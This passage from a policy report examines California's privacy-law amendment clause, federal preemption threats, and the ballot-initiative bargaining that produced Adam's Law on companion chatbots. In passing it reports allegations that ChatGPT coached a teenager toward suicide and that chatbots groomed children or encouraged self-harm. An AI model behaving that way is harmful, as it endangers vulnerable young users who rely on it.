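Legislators have also added neural data to the law's categories of sensitive information. Apart from AB 3286, which is mostly administrative, the changes that passed strengthened the law, as the ratchet's supporters had predicted. CalPrivacy sponsored AB 566, according to the National Law Review's *CALPRIVACY WRAPPED* (2025). It also proposed the wider deletion right that became SB 923. Proposition 24 created a public body with the staff and motive to press for stronger laws, which may matter as much as the limit on weakening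 them.

Two bills in 2022 came closest to testing the clause. One would have made the exemptions permanent, and the other would have extended them to 2026. Both declared that they furthered Proposition 24's purpose, apparently to prepare for a legal challenge that the law firm Hunton thought possible in *California Assembly Introduces Bills to Extend CCPA CPRA Exemptions* (2022). The declaration was hard to defend because section 3 of the measure says the exemptions should last until January 1, 2023.

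In August legislators tried again with AB 1102, which combined a two-year extension with limits on how employers could monitor workers, according to Hunton's *California Legislation Proposes Extending CCPA Exemptions for HR and B2B Data* (2022). They may have added the limits to make the bill count as a gain for privacy, or simply to win votes. Cooley's *California Legislature Declines to Extend the CCPA's HR and B2B Exemptions* (2022) reported that all four bills failed, and the exemptions expired on schedule.

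The clause gave opponents a good legal argument against these bills, but it may not be why they failed. The exemptions would end unless the legislature acted, and legislatures often fail to act for ordinary political reasons. Because the bills failed, the courts also had no occasion to choose between Carrillo's reading and Ross's.

The rule against weakening the law does not require anyone to strengthen it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1542 in 2026, calling its "categorical ban" on selling sensitive data "a step too far", according to Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*.

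It also does not cover the state's other privacy laws. In 2026 Newsom signed SB 690, which limits private lawsuits over website tracking under part of the California Invasion of Privacy Act, a separate statute. The law leaves enforcement of that part to the Attorney General and applies to some pending claims. People can still sue under the same act's wiretapping provisions, but the legislature did not have to amend Proposition 24 to remove another way for individuals to sue over tracking.

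The Delete Act of 2023 is also an ordinary statute, so the clause does not apply to it, and protecting it depends on defeating each bill that would weaken it. The act created a tool, which CalPrivacy launched in January 2026, that lets a person ask every registered data broker to delete their information at once. More than 280,000 Californians had used it by late April. In 2024 data brokers and advertisers backed SB 1076, which would have weakened the act, and EFF helped defeat it through ordinary lobbying.

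### What the agency can weaken

The clause restrains legislators but not CalPrivacy's board, which decides how broadly many of the law's general commands apply. Proposition 24 required the agency to write rules on automated decision-making, the use of software to make decisions about people, such as whom to hire. An early draft covered many systems that merely helped a human decide, as well as some targeted advertising. In November 2024 the board voted 4–1 to begin the formal process of adopting it. Mactaggart, who thought the draft went too far, cast the dissenting vote.

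Business groups and Newsom also pressed for narrower rules. The final version the board adopted in July 2025 covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions, and omits the advertising provisions. These changes did not require the legislature to amend the statute. The founder of the campaign for the ratchet had himself argued for narrower rules, which suggests he saw the ratchet as a guard against lobbying in the legislature, not as a reason to interpret every power broadly.

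The legislature can still go further than the agency. In 2026 it passed SB 947, which bars employers from using automated systems to discipline or fire workers without human review. Alajaji (2026) counted the bill among the year's victories in *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento*.

### Why Congress can override the voters

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, even one that voters passed. Proposition 24's amendment clause binds only California's legislature, so it cannot stop Congress from overriding the measure.

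In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have suspended most state regulation of AI and automated decisions for ten years. The suspension would probably have blocked CalPrivacy's automated decision-making rules. The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1, but other attempts to override state AI laws followed. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), EPIC, a privacy group that has contested federal preemption since December 2025, argues that no president or agency can erase these laws. If EPIC is right, any federal override would have to come from Congress.

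Jay Obernolte, a Republican who voted for AB 375 as a state legislator, is now in Congress and has worked on two proposals to override state laws. In June 2026 he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. He is also one of 11 sponsors, all Republicans, of the SECURE Data Act (H.R. 8413), which would replace state privacy laws with a national standard.

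The SECURE Data Act is the more direct threat to Proposition 24. According to CalPrivacy's letter opposing it, the bill would override state laws related to its provisions, including the CCPA and the Delete Act. Businesses would no longer have to honor browser opt-out signals, and after a consumer's first two requests in a year, they could charge for further requests or ignore them. They would have 45 days to fix any violation, which is longer than the grace period that Proposition 24 abolished. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general would enforce the law, and CalPrivacy would have no enforcement role. The agency was defending its own existence, but it pointed to specific differences between the two laws. It asked Congress to set a minimum that states could exceed.

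California's main defense against being overridden by Congress has been political. *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026) reviews the failure of two national privacy bills, in 2022 and 2024. David Saunders, a privacy lawyer, told Quinlan that some past efforts failed because lawmakers in California and other states opposed overriding their own laws.

Representatives introduced the SECURE Data Act in April 2026. Members divided along party lines at a subcommittee hearing on June 3, according to StateScoop's *House subcommittee splits on SECURE Data Act that preempts state privacy laws* (2026). At the end of August, LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in committee. In September, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of IAPP called the chance of Congress passing a comprehensive privacy law by the end of the year "vanishingly small". The bill will lapse unless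 both houses pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027, but its sponsors can reintroduce it in the next Congress.

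## Has the strategy worked for AI, and what do commentators make of it?

In October 2025 Governor Newsom signed SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots, which are AI systems that can keep up something like a relationship with a user over many conversations. It required companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind minors every three hours that they were talking to a machine. That month he also vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that could foreseeably do certain kinds of harm, such as encouraging self-harm.

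Newsom said AB 1064 might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products, and he promised to work with legislators on a new bill in 2026. In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025), Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that had sponsored AB 1064, blamed the veto on a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" by technology companies. The group then turned to a ballot initiative.

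### From rival initiatives to Adam's Law

About a week after the veto, Common Sense Media filed an initiative that reused much of AB 1064's wording, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*. In December, OpenAI filed a rival measure that largely restated SB 243. Each measure provided that if voters approved both, only the one with more votes would take effect.

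On January 9, 2026, the two sponsors announced a single measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would have required age checks, risk assessments, parental controls and independent audits. CalMatters reported that it left out the bans in Common Sense Media's original measure on student smartphones in schools and on minors using chatbots capable of erotic talk.

Common Sense Media said it had written the merged measure, but the measure formally belonged to OpenAI's side. The filed text, *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), is an amendment to OpenAI's initiative, and its only named proponent was a lawyer at the firm that submitted it. Common Sense Media therefore had no formal power to withdraw the measure or keep it alive. The text amends an ordinary statute, so it needed 546,651 signatures. Some news reports called it a constitutional amendment, which would have needed 874,641.

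The sponsors put the measure on hold in February, about when they had planned to start collecting signatures. Legislators took up the subject in two parallel bills, AB 2023 and SB 1119, and the second became Adam's Law. It is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025 and whose parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him. The bill passed the Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 64–4 on August 31. Newsom signed it on September 10 with 12 other bills to protect children online (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). Most of its requirements begin on July 1, 2027.

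### What the law took from the measure

The table compares the merged measure with the enacted law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

| Provision | Merged measure | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|
| Harms a company must assess | Significant physical injury from suicide, self-harm or threats of violence | Physical, financial and severe psychological harm, serious privacy intrusions, and discrimination |
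| Time limits for minors | Parents may set them | One hour per session and two hours per day unless a parent changes them |
| Sale of minors' data | Allowed with parental consent | Banned for data gathered through the chatbot |
| Lawsuits over the new duties | Attorney General only | Public prosecutors, and children who suffer actual harm from certain violations |
| Maximum penalty | $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 if willful | $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation, $15,000 for an intentional one |
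| Independent audits | Every year | Every two years, starting by 2029 for existing chatbots, with smaller companies exempt until 2032 |
| Later amendment | Two-thirds vote of both houses, in line with the measure's purposes | Simple majority |

Much of the law's wording comes from the measure. Both forbid chatbots from soliciting spending "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship", and they define a company's child safety policy in almost the same words. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 1119* (2026), says the two bills "seek to build on the framework proposed in the initiative".

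But legislators strengthened most of the borrowed provisions. If a chatbot's manipulation left a child severely depressed but not physically injured, that would fall outside the measure's definition of severe harm, so the company would not have had to plan for it. Under Adam's Law, the company must assess that risk, and the child's parents can sue if the distress is serious and resulted from a violation of the rules on, for example, default settings or harmful responses.

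The right to sue was also Mactaggart's main concession in 2018. Common Sense Media gave up that right in a deal with the company, in exchange for the measure's new duties, and legislators restored much of it.

The measure was broader in one respect, covering most chatbots open to the public, whereas the law covers only companion chatbots. The difference may be small in practice, because Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect the law's definition to include some general-purpose chatbots. A company that identifies and excludes minors escapes most of the law's duties, though it must still check ages and explain how it does so.

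### How far did the threat shape the law?

The evidence that a ballot threat led to the law is much weaker for Adam's Law than for the CCPA in 2018. The CCPA would take effect only if Mactaggart withdrew his initiative, but Adam's Law has no such condition. The legislature passed it more than nine weeks after June 25, the last day a measure could qualify for the November ballot, so the sponsors had no initiative left to withdraw.

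By passing SB 243 and AB 1064 in 2025, legislators had also shown that they would restrict chatbots without an initiative. The governor was the obstacle, and he had promised a new bill in his veto message before Common Sense Media filed anything.

Other pressures were growing too. By March 2026, at least seven families had sued OpenAI over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies about chatbots that groomed children or encouraged them to harm themselves. The committee's analysis covers these lawsuits and the letter at length but discusses the initiative in only a few paragraphs.

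In the California Senate's *A Victory for Children*, the law's three legislative authors credited families, advocates and months of negotiation, and did not mention the ballot measure. They had a reason to leave it out, since two of them, Senator Steve Padilla and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had responded to the merger in January by defending the legislature's role.

James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, intended the measure at least partly as leverage. He said in January that "in an ideal world" legislators would quickly pass a similar bill and save his side the cost of a campaign, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026). He expected a comparable package from the legislature "very soon". His group later supported both bills.

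The initiative may have had its greatest effect on OpenAI. In an August 2025 letter, the company urged Newsom to align California's rules with national standards and warned of "a patchwork of state rules" (OpenAI, 2025). Its lobbyists then opposed AB 1064. Five months after the letter, OpenAI had publicly endorsed age checks, audits and parental controls for California, which made it awkward to oppose the same measures in a bill.

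*California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI negotiated over the bill, sometimes heatedly, and then supported it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon also took part in the talks.

OpenAI changed its position after Common Sense Media's filing, so the filing could have caused the change. But the lawsuits and public distrust of AI could have caused it without the filing. Amba Kak, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, argues in AI Now Institute's *AI giants go on charm offensive to avert public backlash* that public fear had made it untenable for AI companies to oppose all regulation, so they tried to shape it instead.

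How strongly Californians felt about chatbots is less clear. Steyer said his group's polls found overwhelming support for stronger protections for children. Klaus and colleagues report a poll from the summer of 2025 in which 46% of Californians were concerned about family members using AI for companionship and 43% were not. That poll question was not about regulation or specifically about children, so both results can be right.

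California would probably have passed a chatbot law in 2026 without the initiative. The initiative more likely contributed by supplying a draft and committing OpenAI to much of its content early. The wider definition of harm and the right to sue came more from legislators and from advocates who opposed the initiative.

No measure was pending during the last two months of bargaining over the bill. The late-June version required annual audits, allowed punitive damages, and made companies notify a linked parent within 12 hours of a substantial risk of harm. The final law requires audits every two years and does not mention punitive damages. If suicide or self-harm seems imminent, a company may either notify the parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line. But legislators also added protections in those months, including a rule against chatbots that express romantic interest in a child.

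### When the regulated company files its own measure

OpenAI's December filing shows how a company can weaken a ballot threat without defeating it at the polls. If two measures conflict and both pass, the one with more votes takes effect and the other is void. A mild measure that wins 62% of the vote would therefore cancel a strict one approved by 58%. Voters confused by two similar measures may also reject both.

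A rival measure also changes the bargain. In the invented example used earlier, going to the voters was worth 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40 to the sponsor. Suppose a company backs a milder rival measure that is worth nothing to the sponsor and would win more votes in half the cases where the strict measure passes. The strict measure's chance of becoming law falls from 60% to 30%, and going to the voters is now worth 0.3 × 100 − 20 = 10. The sponsor should now accept a much weaker deal, even though the company has only had to make its own campaign credible.

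Steyer justified the merger partly on these grounds. In Common Sense Media's announcement (2026), he said the two organizations would work together "rather than confuse voters with competing measures". He called the result the strongest measure of its kind in the country and said his group would pursue "every avenue, from the legislature to the ballot". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told KQED that Common Sense Media had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, and that building trust was important for OpenAI's "societal license" to operate (*OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*).

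Other advocates thought Steyer had given away too much. John Bennett directs the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), which has sponsored state AI laws. He objected that Common Sense Media had negotiated alone with OpenAI and left out groups that had been lobbying alongside it. The tactics also puzzled him. In LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*, he said a sponsor usually proposes something "extremely strong" and then uses it to negotiate with the legislature.

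Bennett's main concern was the amendment clause. If the measure passed, any change would need 54 of 80 votes in the Assembly and 27 of 40 in the Senate. He warned that legislators could not simply "come back and change this in a year or two" as new dangers appeared. Padilla made a similar complaint, although he wrongly believed the measure would amend the constitution.

Adam's Law won more than two-thirds of both houses, so the two-thirds threshold alone would not have stopped it. But the threshold would have strengthened the companies' position in negotiations, because 27 Assembly members could have blocked the bill by voting no or not voting. Amendments also had to further the measure's stated purposes, which included enforcement by the Attorney General. A company could have argued that a new right for families to sue conflicted with that purpose. Proposition 24 avoided the threshold problem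 by letting a simple majority strengthen the law.

In March 2026 a coalition of child safety, civil society and technology policy groups sent a letter asking OpenAI to withdraw the shelved measure completely. EPIC (2026), which signed the letter, said the measure protected OpenAI instead of children and limited families' ability to sue. "A company with this record does not get to write the rules," the coalition wrote. By then the measure was a weak threat for that year's ballot. The state had suggested that sponsors submit signatures by April 17 to leave time for a sample check, so OpenAI had about a month to collect more than half a million.

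### What sponsors without money can do

According to Ballotpedia (2025), the average California initiative campaign in 2024 cost nearly $8.5 million, or $15.08 per required signature. At that rate, a place on the 2026 ballot would cost about $8.2 million. Several people who wanted much stricter control of AI companies filed measures without that much money.

Alexander Oldham, an East Bay resident with no political campaign experience, filed two initiatives on December 1, 2025. One would have created a state commission to oversee large AI companies, and the other would have regulated nonprofits and public benefit corporations that develop AI. State officials estimated that the commission would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, which fees and penalties on the companies would generally cover.

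According to Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*, the state cleared the commission measure for signature gathering on February 5, 2026, and Oldham withdrew it three weeks later. He withdrew his other measure the same day. Oldham said OpenAI had pressured him into dropping them after it became public that he was the stepbrother of a senior employee at Anthropic, a competitor. He said he had written the proposals himself with legal help from chatbots, according to SFist's *East Bay man scraps ballot measures due to pressure from OpenAI* (2026).

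Another campaign proposed a board that could reverse nonprofits' conversions to for-profit companies, including conversions since January 2024. The campaign's website carried an open letter asking Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other rich people to fund it.

Chatbots may have made it cheaper to draft an initiative, but not to collect half a million signatures. Neither Oldham nor the other campaign had a credible plan to collect them, so neither gave legislators a reason to bargain. Oldham's case also suggests that a lone sponsor is easier to discourage than an organization, although the evidence is largely his own account.

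### Whom the tool serves

Supporters of ballot initiatives value them as a way around lobbyists. Common Sense Media's first measure fits that argument well, because the governor had just vetoed the group's bill and an initiative statute doesn't need a governor's signature. But sponsors with commercial interests can use initiatives too. In 2020 Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and Instacart spent $200 million on Proposition 22, which exempted them from a state law that would have given their drivers full employment benefits. The measure required a seven-eighths vote of the legislature for most amendments, far more than either of Mactaggart's initiatives required.

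Companies can also trade an initiative for a law, as the soda industry did in 2018. Beverage companies financed an initiative that would have required two-thirds of local voters to approve any tax increase by a city or county. Legislators feared that this would leave local services short of money. On June 28, the day he signed the CCPA, Governor Brown also signed a ban on new local soda taxes until 2031, and the industry withdrew its initiative. Senator Scott Wiener compared the initiative to a nuclear weapon aimed at the state's governments.

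The two deals that day followed the same procedure but used different kinds of pressure. Mactaggart threatened legislators with a stronger version of the law he wanted, while the soda industry threatened them with damage to local budgets to win something much narrower. An initiative can work as a threat without being good policy, so the number of successful deals is a poor measure of how well the tactic serves the public.

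The 2026 agreement between Uber and the trial lawyers to drop their rival initiatives is harder to classify. It spared voters two expensive campaigns on a technical subject, but both parties were rich, and people without their own initiative had less power over the terms.

In polls that Klaus and colleagues describe, Californians say it is good that voters can make laws, but they also think special interests have too much influence over the process and many initiatives are too complicated. One reply to the objection about money is that ordinary lobbying also favors the rich, and voters can at least reject a company's initiative. This defense is weaker for withdrawal deals because voters never get to judge them.

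Critics also say that ballot deadlines produce hurried laws, and the rush to pass the CCPA supports them. Adam's Law was negotiated for months, and the ordinary legislative process visibly changed it. In July the committee's staff suggested that Padilla respond to requests for a ban on simulated intimacy with children, and the final law included rules against simulating romantic interest and encouraging emotional reliance. Both supporters and opponents of the bill told the committee they preferred this process to an initiative. Common Sense Media could fairly answer that the ordinary process had ended in a veto the year before.

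Few commentators have compared the AI measures directly with Mactaggart's. Klaus and colleagues cite Proposition 22, as does CalMatters, and a 2022 initiative on electric vehicles as precedents. Bennett's description of the usual tactic closely fits the 2018 campaign, though he did not name it. Mactaggart settled with legislators after he had enough verified signatures to force a vote, whereas Common Sense Media settled with OpenAI before the merged measure had any verified signatures.
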